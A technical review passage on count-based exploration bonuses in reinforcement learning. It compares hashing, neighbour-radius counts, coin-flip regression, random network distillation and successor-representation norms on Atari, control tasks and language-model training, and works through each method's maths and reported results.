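Tang and colleagues ran experiments on six Atari games that require a lot of exploration. They used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which improves a policy in small updates using only fresh experience. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, with three runs for the autoencoder version and five for the others. The last column shows results from earlier work for DQN with the bonus based on density pseudo-counts.

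| Game | TRPO, no bonus | Pixel codes | BASS codes | Autoencoder codes | DQN, density pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 4,683 | 3,150 | 5,214 | 1,450 |
| Gravitar | 486 | 468 | 604 | 482 | – |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 238 | 75 | 3,439 |
| Solaris | 2,758 | 2,897 | 1,201 | 4,467 | – |
| Venture | 121 | 263 | 616 | 445 | 369 |

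Even hash codes computed from raw pixels clearly improved on plain TRPO in Freeway, Frostbite and Venture. None of the three codes was best in every game. BASS helped most in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where object positions matter, but more than halved the score in Solaris. Two agents with no exploration bonus, Gorila and DQN Pop-Art, had published scores above 1,100 on Venture.

The large score gap between hashed counts and density pseudo-counts on Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence about the quality of the counts, because the learning algorithms also differed. The pseudo-counts were used with DQN, which can train on a rare success many times, and the hashed counts with TRPO, which discards it after one update. With A3C, which also learns from fresh experience, the same density bonus scored less than TRPO with BASS. When Tang and colleagues gave the policy the console's memory instead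 of the screen and kept the BASS codes, the score rose from 238 to 2,500, so the counts were evidently good enough for much higher scores than the image-based policy achieved.

They also tested SimHash on four simulated control tasks that give no reward until the agent succeeds. In one, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. In another, a two-legged runner earns its first reward only after moving five units forward. They used 32-bit codes and ran each method five times. TRPO with random noise in its actions never earned a reward on any task, while TRPO with the hash bonus reached the goal on all four.

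VIME rewards an agent for what it learns about the effects of its actions. Compared with VIME's published results, SimHash did equally well on the car task, better on a task where a swimmer gathers objects, and worse on the runner. These are strong results for a method with no model to train, although the problems are small by present standards.

*VDSC* (Captari, Sasso and Sabatelli, 2024) uses the counts to decide when a Rainbow agent takes a random action, rather than to change the reward. The method compares 1/√n for the current state with its recent average, and a higher value makes a random action more likely. It averages this probability with one from a second signal, the gap between the value the agent predicted five steps earlier and what it has received since. Random actions make up only about 1 per cent of all actions. Because only the comparison with recent values matters, an error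 that multiplies every count by the same factor has no effect. On Frostbite and Gravitar, the combined method outscored ε-greedy exploration and NoisyNets, although with only three runs per game. Either signal alone performed about as well as the existing methods.

### What a code should leave out

Tang and colleagues wrote a hash function by hand to find out what held their agent back on Montezuma's Revenge. It used the player's position, the room number and a few other facts from the console's memory, such as whether the player had taken the key. Rounding the position to a grid size of 10 raised the score after 50 million steps from 2,598 to 3,533, but a grid size of 60 lowered it to 1,921. With the grid size of 10, the best agent eventually reached 6,600.

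They then added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms to the hash code, which a player needs to know to dodge them. The average score after 1,000 training iterations was 5,661 without enemy positions and 1,672 with them. Each new arrangement of enemies produced a new code, so the agent could collect bonuses by watching them from a distance instead of looking for other rooms. Replacing the enemy positions with random numbers lowered the score less, to 3,112. The policy could see the enemies in every case and only the counts changed, so a feature needed for choosing actions can still lower the score when it is included in the count.

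General-purpose codes are limited in what they can achieve. SimHash and BASS both group frames by how they look, and the researchers found that the BASS codes separated enemy positions clearly but gave no special weight to a change of room.

### Hash codes for language models

*CDE* (Dai, Song et al., 2025) tested SimHash on a language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. Each state was a problem together with the model's complete response. The model's last layer computes a vector for each token, and the researchers represented the whole text by either one vector near the end or the average of all the vectors. SimHash turned that vector into a code, and responses with rare codes earned a bonus.

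Most responses fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts could hardly distinguish common lines of reasoning from rare ones. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the vectors, since a single vector may not capture how one long argument differs from another.

The collision formula shows how this can happen. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are 8 degrees apart and share a 16-bit code almost half the time. Longer codes, or subtracting the average vector before hashing, would spread the responses over more cells. However, if the vectors mainly reflect wording or length, finer cells would separate responses by those features instead of their reasoning.

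The evidence against hash counts here comes from the spread of visits in a preliminary experiment, not from a comparison of final scores. Dai and colleagues then rewarded responses to which the model assigned low probability, which raised average accuracy from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent on four sets of mathematics problems. They also tried rewarding disagreement among several value estimates, which they proved approximates a count-based bonus for problems with a linear structure.

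### Counting neighbours within a radius

Any fixed set of cells has boundaries, and two nearly identical states on either side of a boundary get separate counts. *SUN* avoids this by centring a ball of radius ρ on each stored state and counting the other stored states inside it. When a new state arrives, the program compares it with every stored state, sets its count to the number of neighbours plus one, and adds 1 to each neighbour's count. This search makes adding a state slow, but looking up a count afterwards takes a single step.

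The method uses one radius for variables with different units, so it first divides each variable by its interquartile range, which a few extreme values barely affect. These scales must eventually stay fixed, because the program updates only the counts of a new state's neighbours. If a distant new state increases the scale, two stored states that were just outside each other's radius become neighbours, but neither count goes up. *SUN* therefore freezes the scales when they have almost stopped changing and rebuilds all the counts once. Changes to an autoencoder's codes make counts outdated for the same reason, but *SUN* can recount from its stored data.

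*SUN* compared agents that used radius counts with agents that counted visits to the cells of a grid with 50 cells along each dimension. It calls the grid counts true counts, although they also depend on where the cell boundaries fall. Agents with grid counts covered the space somewhat better in most environments. The radius counts came close for most values of ρ, and in problems with few dimensions the results changed little once ρ was at least 0.1. In one small maze with narrow corridors, the two largest radii led to faster coverage than the grid, perhaps because the grid cells fitted the corridors badly. The researchers tuned only the radius.

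Small radii failed, and they failed sooner in problems with more dimensions. The volume of a ball in M dimensions is proportional to ρ^M, so halving the radius divides the volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight. If 10,000 states are spread evenly over a region 4 units wide in every dimension, a ball of radius 0.25 contains about 120 of them in two dimensions, but only about 0.00001 on average in eight. Nearly every state in the eight-dimensional region then has a count of 1, so the counts no longer show which states are rare. To contain 120 states in eight dimensions, the ball would need a radius of almost 2, half the width of the region, and the states inside it would hardly be similar.

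Real data usually fill much less of the space, which makes the problem milder but does not remove it. In an eight-dimensional lunar-landing task, performance improved with every increase in the radius, and only the largest radius, 0.5, was adequate. There were no true counts for comparison, because a grid with 50 cells per dimension also leaves almost every occupied cell with a single visit.

The Atari results with BASS and autoencoder codes show that counts can help an agent that sees only images, if most of the detail is discarded first. *SUN*'s conclusion that counts are ineffective for images, whatever the method of approximation, is therefore too broad. Its reason, that nearly every image is unique, is fair for counting neighbours among raw images.

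## Counting by regression on random targets

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, by Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, estimates visit counts with ordinary regression, in which a network learns to predict numbers from examples. Their coin-flip network is trained to predict random numbers, and the size of its predictions indicates how often the agent has visited a state. Unlike hashing, this method doesn't require someone to decide in advance which states belong together, and unlike counting with a density model, it doesn't require a density model that learns in a particular way.

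### Why coin flips count visits

At each visit to a state, the program flips d fair coins, writes each result as +1 or −1, and stores the list with the state. A network trains by least squares to predict the list from the state. If the agent has visited a state once, the network can learn its list exactly, so every squared output is 1. After many visits, the state has many conflicting lists, and the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero.

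The proof needs only one coin. Suppose a state has occurred n times, with flips c₁ to cₙ. The single number z that minimises the sum of the squared errors (cᵢ − z)² is the mean of the flips, and its square is

z² = (1/n²) (Σ cᵢ² + Σ cᵢcⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different flips. Every cᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is n. Different flips are independent and average zero, so each product cᵢcⱼ also averages zero. Therefore

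E[z²] = n/n² = 1/n

With d coins, the program averages the d squared outputs, and the square root of that average is the bonus 1/√N̂.

After four visits, all four flips agree with probability 1/8, which makes z² equal to 1. They split three to one with probability 1/2, which gives 1/4, and evenly with probability 3/8, which gives 0. The average is the correct value of 1/n, 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.31, and an even split gives an infinite count. After n visits, the variance of z² is 2/n² − 2/n³, and averaging over d coins divides it by d. With the 20 coins that Lobel and colleagues used, the standard deviation falls to 0.07, and estimates within that distance of 0.25 correspond to counts between 3.1 and 5.5.

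The relative error of the estimate depends on the number of coins, not the number of visits. With 20 coins, the error in 1/n is about 32 per cent whether the agent has visited the state 100 times or 10,000 times, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take 200 coins. Inverting this noisy estimate to get the count makes the count about 11 per cent too high on average with 20 coins. The bonus is only about 1 per cent too low, because taking the square root reduces the noise.

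Any random number with mean 0 and variance 1 would also give 1/n on average, but Lobel and colleagues prove that coin flips give the smallest variance. The advantage is largest for new states. After one visit, a squared coin flip is always 1, while the square of a normally distributed number has a standard deviation of 1.4.

### What the count still depends on

The count comes from the network's best fit to the stored coin flips rather than from the effect of the latest training step. The network therefore does not have to output probabilities, be learning-positive or train exactly once on each visit, and programmers can use minibatches and any architecture that suits the input.

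However, the proof covers only states that recur exactly. If every state were unique, a large enough network could memorise each state's flips and give every state a count of 1. A useful pseudo-count therefore requires a network that does not fit every state separately. Lobel and colleagues analysed the simplest such case, a linear network, for which the expected inverse count of state s is

s (SᵀS)⁻¹ sᵀ

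Here s is a row of features and S is the table of all visited states, one per row. If each state has its own feature, the formula returns the exact count. But if the agent has visited (1, 0) and (0, 1) a hundred times each, the formula gives the unvisited state (1, 1) an inverse count of 0.02, or a count of 50 and a bonus of 0.14. That bonus equals the standard error of the predicted reward in Osband and colleagues' example with the same features. In the linear case, the network therefore measures how precisely a regression on those features could predict a noisy reward, which may be more useful than the number of visits.

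The count also depends on the number of features. In a linear network with p independent features and m visited states, the inverse counts of those states average p/m. For 20,000 states, that average corresponds to a count of about 600 with 32 features and about 5 with 4,096.

States unlike any in the data are a particular problem because the network's output for them tends to be near zero, which implies a very high count. In the pump and valve example, suppose +1 means on or open, −1 means off or shut, and the data contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A linear network that starts with zero weights outputs exactly 0 for the unseen state (1, −1), so that state's estimated count is infinite.

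Lobel and colleagues prevent this by adding the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that its squared outputs average 1. As long as the trainable network outputs 0 for a new state, that state starts with a count of about 1. The trainable network learns to cancel the fixed one in states the agent has visited. If it also cancels the fixed output in a state the agent has not visited, that state is still overcounted.

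Finally, the estimate depends on the replay buffer, which stores the past states used to form minibatches. Uniform sampling would spend most of the training on familiar states, so Lobel and colleagues favour states that have a low estimated count or have had little training. This does not bias the estimate in the long run, because all copies of a state become equally likely to be drawn. Deleting old records does bias it, because a familiar state looks new again once its records are gone. For Montezuma's Revenge they used a buffer of 20 million states, 40 per cent of all the agent's steps, and reserved 160 gigabytes of memory instead of the usual 16. A buffer of 5 million did slightly worse.

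### Tests against true counts and on nine tasks

Lobel and colleagues compared estimates with true counts in a grid of 42 by 42 cells that the agent saw only as an image. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonuses were close to the true 1/√N. PixelCNN counts had the wrong scale and gave the same bonus to cells visited once and cells visited 25 times. The bonus from random network distillation (RND) followed the trend better than PixelCNN's, but it had much more scatter than the coin-flip network's and fell too fast for familiar cells. The pattern was similar on images of a taxi game, where differences in how the agents explored could not explain it because all the data came from a random policy.

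These experiments test how well the method counts exact repeats. Visited cells in the grid averaged at least 57 visits each. The results provide little evidence about images that never recur, for which no true count exists.

The nine exploration tasks were Montezuma's Revenge and eight simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. Three of the control tasks used a robot arm, four used a robotic hand, and one required a four-legged robot to cross a U-shaped maze. Each method had nine runs per control task. Lobel and colleagues set up each arm task at three levels of difficulty, and the coin-flip bonus beat RND on six of the resulting nine versions and tied on one. It also beat RND on four of the other five control tasks. The largest gains were in the maze and in a task where the hand had to move a ball, the two tasks on which an agent without a bonus never earned a reward.

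On the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, the coin-flip network, PixelCNN and RND all clearly beat plain Rainbow over 12 runs and performed similarly to each other. The coin-flip network outperformed RND when the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action more often, and also in the grid when they replaced more of the agent's actions with random ones. They had expected this because a bonus of 1/√N is designed for environments where the agent must average over noisy outcomes.

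### Random network distillation

Lobel and colleagues also tried replacing every coin flip with zero. The bonus was still high for states seen for the first time, but it was almost zero for states visited more than once. When every target is zero, the trainable network only has to cancel the output of the fixed random network, which is essentially what happens in RND.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced that method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. A target network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a vector f(s). A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to output the same vector, and the bonus is its squared error:

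‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports a test on handwritten digits in which the predictor was trained on many zeros and varying numbers of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. The method takes little compute to run on many copies of a game at once. The paper's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

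Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a predictor unable to represent the target, and training that fails to find the best predictor. RND removes the second cause by using a fixed function as the target, and designers can avoid the third by choosing a predictor large enough to represent that function. The remaining error can come from lack of data, which should drive exploration, or from imperfect training.

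The error is not a calibrated count because the target for a state is the same at every visit. One visit supplies all the information needed to match that target, so a perfectly trained predictor would have no error whether it had seen the state once or 1,000 times. Any gradual decline in the error reflects the speed of training. For example, if each visit removed a tenth of the remaining error, the squared error would fall to 12 per cent of its initial value after 10 visits and to less than a billionth after 100. An inverse count would be 0.1 after 10 visits and 0.01 after 100.

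The error also has no natural unit, because it depends on the scale of the target's outputs, which can differ between states and between environments. Burda and colleagues therefore rescale the observations and divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. This keeps the bonus in a usable range but does not convert it into a number of visits.

### Several random targets

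Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, identify "bonus inconsistency" as RND's main limitation and say that the RND bonus often doesn't distinguish states well enough. Their predictor learns from a distribution of random networks instead of a single network, which implicitly incorporates a pseudo-count.

Suppose several fixed networks produce outputs with mean μ and variance σ² for a state, and each visit trains the predictor on one of these outputs, picked at random. As with coin flips, the best prediction after n visits is the mean of the n picks, and its square averages μ² + σ²/n. The program can compute μ and σ² from the fixed networks and solve for n. If two networks output 1 and 5, then μ is 3 and σ² is 4. After four visits the squared prediction averages 9 + 4/4 = 10. A single output gives a noisy estimate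 that can even be negative, so the program needs to average over many outputs.

Coin flips correspond to μ = 0 and σ² = 1. RND uses a single target, so σ² is 0 and the best prediction does not depend on n.

Yang and colleagues report better results than RND on hard exploration problems with little extra computation. Their method also works as a penalty in offline learning. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) had already adapted RND for this use. A later variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, draws the targets from normal distributions. Its analysis assumes these distributions are independent across states, but a neural network estimates their parameters and may give similar states similar distributions.

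### Counting responses in preference training

Language models learn to follow instructions partly from preferences, which are judgements about which of two responses is better. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a count bonus to this training, in a method called COPO. In each of three rounds the model writes new responses, a small reward model ranks them against existing ones, and the language model trains on the best and worst. The training objective combines direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs, with a bonus proportional to

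1 / √(N̂(x, y) + 0.01)

where x is the prompt and y the response. A fixed language model converts each pair into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a small coin-flip network with layers of 32 and 20 units estimates its count. Bai and colleagues prove that a related bonus explores efficiently if the reward is a linear function of known features, and that it reduces to a visit count in a table. The proof does not cover the neural version.

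The COPO paper compares COPO with DPO trained in the same rounds and with SELM, which seeks potentially high-reward responses without counting. The figures are win rates after the third round, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of instruction following.

| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, 20% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO in rounds | 22.2 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
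| SELM | 24.3 | 34.7 | 29.3 |
| COPO | 26.9 | 35.5 | 31.8 |

The advantage over both rivals on Llama was larger with a fifth of the data, which fits the idea that exploration matters more when the initial data cover less. On Llama, a bonus weight of 0.1 gave a score of 35.5, compared with 33.8 for 0.01 and 34.8 for 0.5. The bonus also raised the score of KTO, another preference method, from 35.9 to 37.1. With a stronger reward model, COPO scored 41.8 and SELM scored 39.2.

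COPO's gains are less secure than they look in the table. Without the length correction, SELM beat COPO on Llama by 34.8 to 32.9. In the last round on Zephyr, COPO's responses grew longer, perhaps because a longer response is an easy way to be novel, and its length-corrected win rate fell from 27.2 to 26.9. COPO also updated only a small set of added weights, while the other methods updated the whole model, so the count was not the only difference between them.

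### Counting tokens in reasoning

*Count Counts* applies the coin-flip network to language models that learn to solve problems from a reward for the final answer. Its method, MERCI, treats the text up to each token as a state. A separate copy of the language model converts each state into a vector, and a coin-flip network with 20 outputs estimates the state's inverse count. The next state is the old text plus the chosen token, so only the reward is uncertain. If errors at different steps are independent, their variances add, and the bonus should be the square root of the total. Over 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, the bonus would be 10, whereas adding the standard deviations would give 100.

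MERCI alters this bonus considerably. In mathematics it keeps only the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest values (20 per cent in database queries), discards isolated ones and removes material unrelated to the task, such as needless computer code. It then divides the bonus by the length of the response and compares the result with those for other responses to the same problem. Only responses with an above-average bonus gain anything, and a cap prevents the bonus from turning a negative training signal into a positive one.

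This comparison cancels any error that multiplies all the counts by the same factor, so MERCI makes little use of the calibration that distinguishes coin flips from RND. Neither *Count Counts* nor Bai and colleagues ran RND as a baseline, so it is unclear whether a simpler novelty signal would have done as well.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. MERCI raised average accuracy from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent when added to GRPO, a common training algorithm, and from 42.2 to 44.9 per cent when added to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. On the 2025 AIME competition, adding MERCI to GRPO raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 50 to 60 per cent, a difference of only three of the 30 problems. For Llama-3.1-8B writing database queries, adding MERCI to GRPO raised accuracy from 60.7 to 63.0 per cent on the Bird test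 and from 74.7 to 78.0 per cent on Spider. Training still narrowed the range of answers. The original Llama model solved 94.6 per cent of the Spider problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the model trained with GRPO and MERCI solved 85.6 per cent.

The mathematics ablations, which all use GRPO, show how much the results depend on the filtering. The "solved at least once" measure allows 8 to 256 attempts, depending on the test. The paper gives plain GRPO an average of 65.8 on this measure, but its six scores average 65.2.

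| Version | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 40.5 | 65.2 |
| Full MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| Adding standard deviations instead of variances | 41.9 | 66.2 |
| Keeping low-valued and isolated tokens | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| Separate bonus for each token | 39.3 | 63.2 |
| Keeping irrelevant material | 38.9 | 63.8 |

The theoretically correct sum of variances adds only 0.3 points of accuracy over the cruder sum. Removing irrelevant material adds 3.3 points, and without that step the model does worse than with no bonus. The coin-flip network gives high values to rare code and symbols as well as to new lines of reasoning, so the designers still have to specify which kinds of novelty to reward.

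## Counts hidden in the successor representation

Each estimator described so far needs an extra model or table just to measure novelty. In *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2020) instead derive a novelty signal from the successor representation, which an agent may already be learning. Peter Dayan introduced this representation in 1993. For each state, it lists how often the agent can expect to visit every state in future. Its main use is to help agents adapt when rewards change.

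### Expected future visits

For a given policy, the successor representation of state s has one entry for every state s′:

Ψ(s, s′) = E[ Σ γ^t 1{S_t = s′} | S₀ = s ]

Here S_t is the state after t steps, the sum runs over all t from 0, and 1{·} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Each entry is therefore a discounted number of visits. If an agent alternates between states A and B and γ is 0.9, the entries in the row for A are 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B.

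The value of s is the sum of the row's entries, each multiplied by the reward in that entry's state. When the rewards change, the agent can reuse the same row to compute the new value of s under its policy.

The agent can learn the table by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next state. After a move from s to s′, the program updates every entry j in the row for s:

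Ψ̂(s, j) ← Ψ̂(s, j) + η [ 1{s = j} + γ Ψ̂(s′, j) − Ψ̂(s, j) ]

Here η is the step size.

### Why the norm grows, and why it stops

The ℓ1 norm of a row is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the table starts at zero, no entry becomes negative, so the norm m(s) is simply the row's total. Adding up the update over all j gives

m(s) ← m(s) + η [ 1 + γ m(s′) − m(s) ]

The agent learns m(s), the norm of the successor representation's row for state s, exactly as it would learn the value of s if every step earned a reward of 1. The norm starts at zero and rises as the agent updates the row, which it does once per visit to s. Machado and colleagues therefore use 1/m(s) as an exploration bonus.

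For a state that always leads back to itself, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the norm rises as follows:

| Visits | Norm | Bonus 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 6.34 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

The norm levels off at 10 because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). Every state has the same limit, since a reward of 1 per step adds up to the same discounted total wherever the agent starts. The norm therefore reflects visit counts only during learning, and it is almost the same after a thousand visits as after a million. During learning, it also depends on the step size. With η = 0.01, the norm after 100 visits would be 0.95 instead of 6.34.

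Yu, Burgess and colleagues (2023) object in *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* that an agent may know how states connect without knowing where the rewards are. Once the agent has learned the connections, the bonus is the same everywhere and doesn't help it find the rewards.

The common limit also depends on the process never ending. If an episode always ends when the agent leaves s, the norm of s settles at 1, and the bonus for s stays ten times as large as that of a familiar state in an endless task.

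### The substochastic theorem

Temporal-difference estimates are hard to analyse while they are still changing, so Machado and colleagues study a simpler quantity. Let n(s) be the number of times the agent has left s, and n(s, s′) the number of times it went from s to s′. They estimate the transition probabilities as

P̃(s′ | s) = n(s, s′) / (n(s) + 1)

The extra 1 stands for a "phantom" transition that leads nowhere. The probabilities out of s therefore add up to n/(n + 1) instead of 1, which makes the table of probabilities substochastic. The successor representation computed from this table, Ψ̃, has norms that start low and approach the true value as n grows. The theorem states that

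γ/(n(s) + 1) − γ²/(1 − γ) ≤ (1 + γ) − ‖Ψ̃(s)‖₁ ≤ γ/(n(s) + 1)

The inequality is correct but too loose to support Machado and colleagues' conclusion that the norm implicitly counts visits. At γ = 0.9, the count term γ/(n + 1) is at most 0.9, while the two bounds are 8.1 apart. The bounds allow a norm anywhere from 1 to 9.1 for a state the agent has never left, and from 1.9 to 10 for one it has left countless times, so a norm of 5 is consistent with any count.

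The gap between the bounds shrinks as the discount factor γ decreases, but it is smaller than the largest possible count term only when γ is below 0.5. The experiments worked best with γ set to 0.95 and 0.99, which give gaps of 18 and 98.

The gap comes from a step in the proof that splits the norm into three parts: the present state, the next step and everything later. The proof calculates the first two exactly, but it only bounds the third, which depends on the counts of other states, by its smallest and largest possible values.

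### A busy junction that looks new

An exact formula shows how much those other counts matter. By the definition of Ψ̃, and with m(s) now standing for its norm,

m(s) = 1 + γ × n/(n + 1) × (average norm of the states that followed s)

Suppose an agent has left a junction 99 times, each time to a different state, and has taken one transition from each of those states, which led back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, each of the 99 states has a norm of 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.82. The junction's norm is 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 1.82 = 2.62.

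Suppose the agent has left a state only once, towards a self-looping state that it has left 99 times. The looping state has a norm of 1/(1 − 0.891), or 9.17, so the state before it has a norm of 1 + 0.45 × 9.17 = 5.13. The junction has 99 times as many departures as the state left once, but it looks newer and its bonus of 1/m is about twice as large.

Rewriting the formula makes the reason clearer. Let u(s) be the amount by which the norm falls short of its limit, 1/(1 − γ). Then

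u(s) = γ/((1 − γ)(n + 1)) + γ × n/(n + 1) × (average u of the states that followed s)

This has the form of a Bellman equation with a bonus proportional to 1/(n + 1), like Kolter and Ng's. The norm therefore measures the novelty of both a state and what usually comes after it. In the example, the junction's own count contributes only 0.09 of its 7.38 shortfall, while the other state's own count contributes 4.5 of its 4.87 shortfall.

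This is a fault in an estimate of how often the agent has visited a state, but it can be an advantage when choosing where the agent should go next, because the junction leads to 99 barely explored states. Most pseudo-counts, by contrast, describe only the current state.

The look-ahead has drawbacks even for exploration. The state with one departure may have other actions that the agent has never tried, yet its norm makes it look fairly familiar. The formula also averages over the agent's past actions. If 98 of the junction's 99 departures had led to the familiar looping state and one to a new state, its norm would be 9.11, compared with 9.17 if all 99 had led to the looping state, so the unexplored route would hardly affect the bonus. MBIE-EB takes the maximum over actions instead, so one promising route is enough to attract the agent. Finally, an agent that receives the norm bonus as a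 reward propagates that bonus backwards again when learning Q-values, so it counts the same future novelty more than once.

### RiverSwim and SixArms

Machado and colleagues first tested the bonus on two small problems where a modest reward is easy to find and much larger ones are hard to reach. RiverSwim has six states in a row, with a current that pushes the agent back towards a reward of 5. SixArms has six actions with different chances of leading to a rewarding state, and the best state gives a reward of 6,000 per step.

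They added β/‖Ψ̂(s)‖₁ to the reward of Sarsa, an algorithm that learns Q-values from the actions the agent takes. Their program updates the row before computing the bonus, which avoids division by zero. They also tested a model-based agent that plans with estimated transitions and subtracts β times the norm of Ψ̃. The table gives total rewards in millions. The last three algorithms use explicit counts to explore and have theoretical guarantees. Their figures come from Strehl and Littman's charts.

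| Algorithm | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Sarsa with the norm bonus | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Planning with the substochastic norm | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| E³ | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| R-MAX | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| MBIE | 3.3 | 9.3 |

The bonus raised Sarsa's reward about fiftyfold in RiverSwim and fourfold in SixArms. The comparison is fair in tuning, since the researchers searched 1,500 parameter settings for each version. Yu and colleagues obtained similar average rewards with the bonus in their own runs, 1.20 million in RiverSwim and 1.03 million in SixArms.

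In RiverSwim, the norm grew faster than √n but slower than n, where n is the number of visits. The chosen parameters help to explain why it did not level off. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the best step size, 0.01, which was also the smallest that Machado and colleagues tried, a self-looping state would reach only 39 per cent of its final norm after 1,000 visits. The experiment lasted 5,000 steps, so it ended before the norm could level off and stop reflecting the visit count.

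The bonus did much worse in grid worlds with no reward, where Yu and colleagues measured how many cells an agent had visited. Sarsa with the norm bonus failed to reach half the cells within 8,000 steps in three of the four grids. Their method uses the columns of the table as well as the rows. A column's total measures how easily the agent reaches a state from everywhere else, and their reward penalises moves into states that are easy to reach. Their method covered all four grids fastest, and an ablation suggests that the columns account for most of the benefit.

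The sign of the rewards may explain part of this difference. All Q-values started at zero and the norm bonus is always positive, so an action the agent has tried soon looks better than one it hasn't. The column-based reward is never positive, so untried actions look better. A comparison with equally optimistic starting values would show how much of the failure is due to the norm itself.

In *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, Yu and Lengyel (2026) build the table from multi-step skills as well as single actions, and test it in randomly generated mazes. An agent using the norm bonus from this table still covered the maze slowly, but it found hidden goals more often than agents using either the norm bonus or the column-based reward from an ordinary table. These mazes are also small enough for the agent to keep a table.

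### Counting learned features in Atari games

Successor features extend the idea to problems with too many states for a table. They replace the indicator for each state with a vector of features φ(s):

ψ(s) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(S_t) | S₀ = s ]

If each state has its own feature, ψ is the ordinary successor representation. Machado and colleagues used features from a hidden layer of a DQN agent, which are never negative, and scaled them so that ‖φ(s)‖₁ = 1. Each step then adds exactly 1 to the norm of ψ before discounting, as in the tabular case, so with γ = 0.99 the norm should converge to 100 for every state. The bonus was 0.05/‖ψ(s)‖₁.

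If the network could adjust the features to reduce the error in its successor predictions, it could eliminate that error by setting both the features and the predictions to zero. The researchers therefore stopped that training signal from reaching the features. They trained the features on Q-values and on predicting the next frame. Next-frame prediction gives the network something to learn before the agent finds any reward.

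The scores below are averages after 100 million frames, over ten runs for the norm bonus and for the version with no bonus. All the DQN agents used the mixed Monte Carlo update. The version with no bonus also lacked the frame prediction.

| Game | No bonus | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | Norm bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 29.5 | 29.2 | 29.4 | – | 29.4 |
| Gravitar | 1,078 | 200 | 275 | 790 | 457 |
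| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,942 | 1,672 | 525 | 1,395 |
| Private Eye | 113 | 33 | 14,386 | 61 | 104 |
| Solaris | 2,245 | 1,147 | 2,279 | 1,270 | 1,890 |
| Venture | 1,220 | 0 | 856 | 954 | 1,349 |

The norm bonus outscored CTS in five of the six games and RND in four of five, without a density model. However, adding the bonus to the agent clearly raised scores only in Montezuma's Revenge, and lowered them in Gravitar and Solaris. Much of the lead over CTS therefore comes from the rest of the agent.

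On Montezuma's Revenge, removing the bonus reduced the average score from 1,395 to about 400, and removing frame prediction reduced it to 100, although these two tests had only four runs each. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,122 for the full agent.

Machado and colleagues found similar results with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which averaged 1,779 on Montezuma's Revenge. They take this as a sign that the choice of norm matters little, and say that the ℓ1 norm is at most √2 times the ℓ2 norm. That limit holds only for vectors with two entries; with d entries, the factor can be as large as √d. The two norms can also behave quite differently after learning. At γ = 0.9, a state that leads only to itself ends with an ℓ2 norm of 10, while a state from which future visits are spread evenly over 100 states ends with an ℓ2 norm of 1. Both have an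 ℓ1 norm of 10. The ℓ2 norm therefore still differs between states after learning, but it reflects how concentrated the agent's future visits are, not how often the agent has visited the state.

### A version that includes rewards

The successor representation ignores rewards. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) studies an alternative, the default representation, which includes them. Both sum over all paths from s to s′, weighted by their probability under a fixed policy. The successor representation also multiplies each path's weight by γ for every step, while the default representation multiplies it by exp(r/λ), where r is the path's total reward and λ is a constant. Rewards are negative in this setting. If every step has a reward of −1 and λ is 10, each step multiplies the weight by 0.90, much as a discount factor of 0.90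 would. A step with a reward of −20 multiplies it by 0.14.

Their exploration term was β log ‖Z(s, a)‖₂, where Z(s, a) is the row for a state-action pair. Since a norm learned from zero grows with visits, this term favours new pairs only if β is negative. Over 100 runs, Sarsa had these total rewards, in millions, with 95 per cent intervals:

| Bonus | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| Successor representation | 1.21 ± 0.57 | 1.07 ± 2.71 |
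| Default representation | 2.96 ± 0.25 | 3.52 ± 4.57 |

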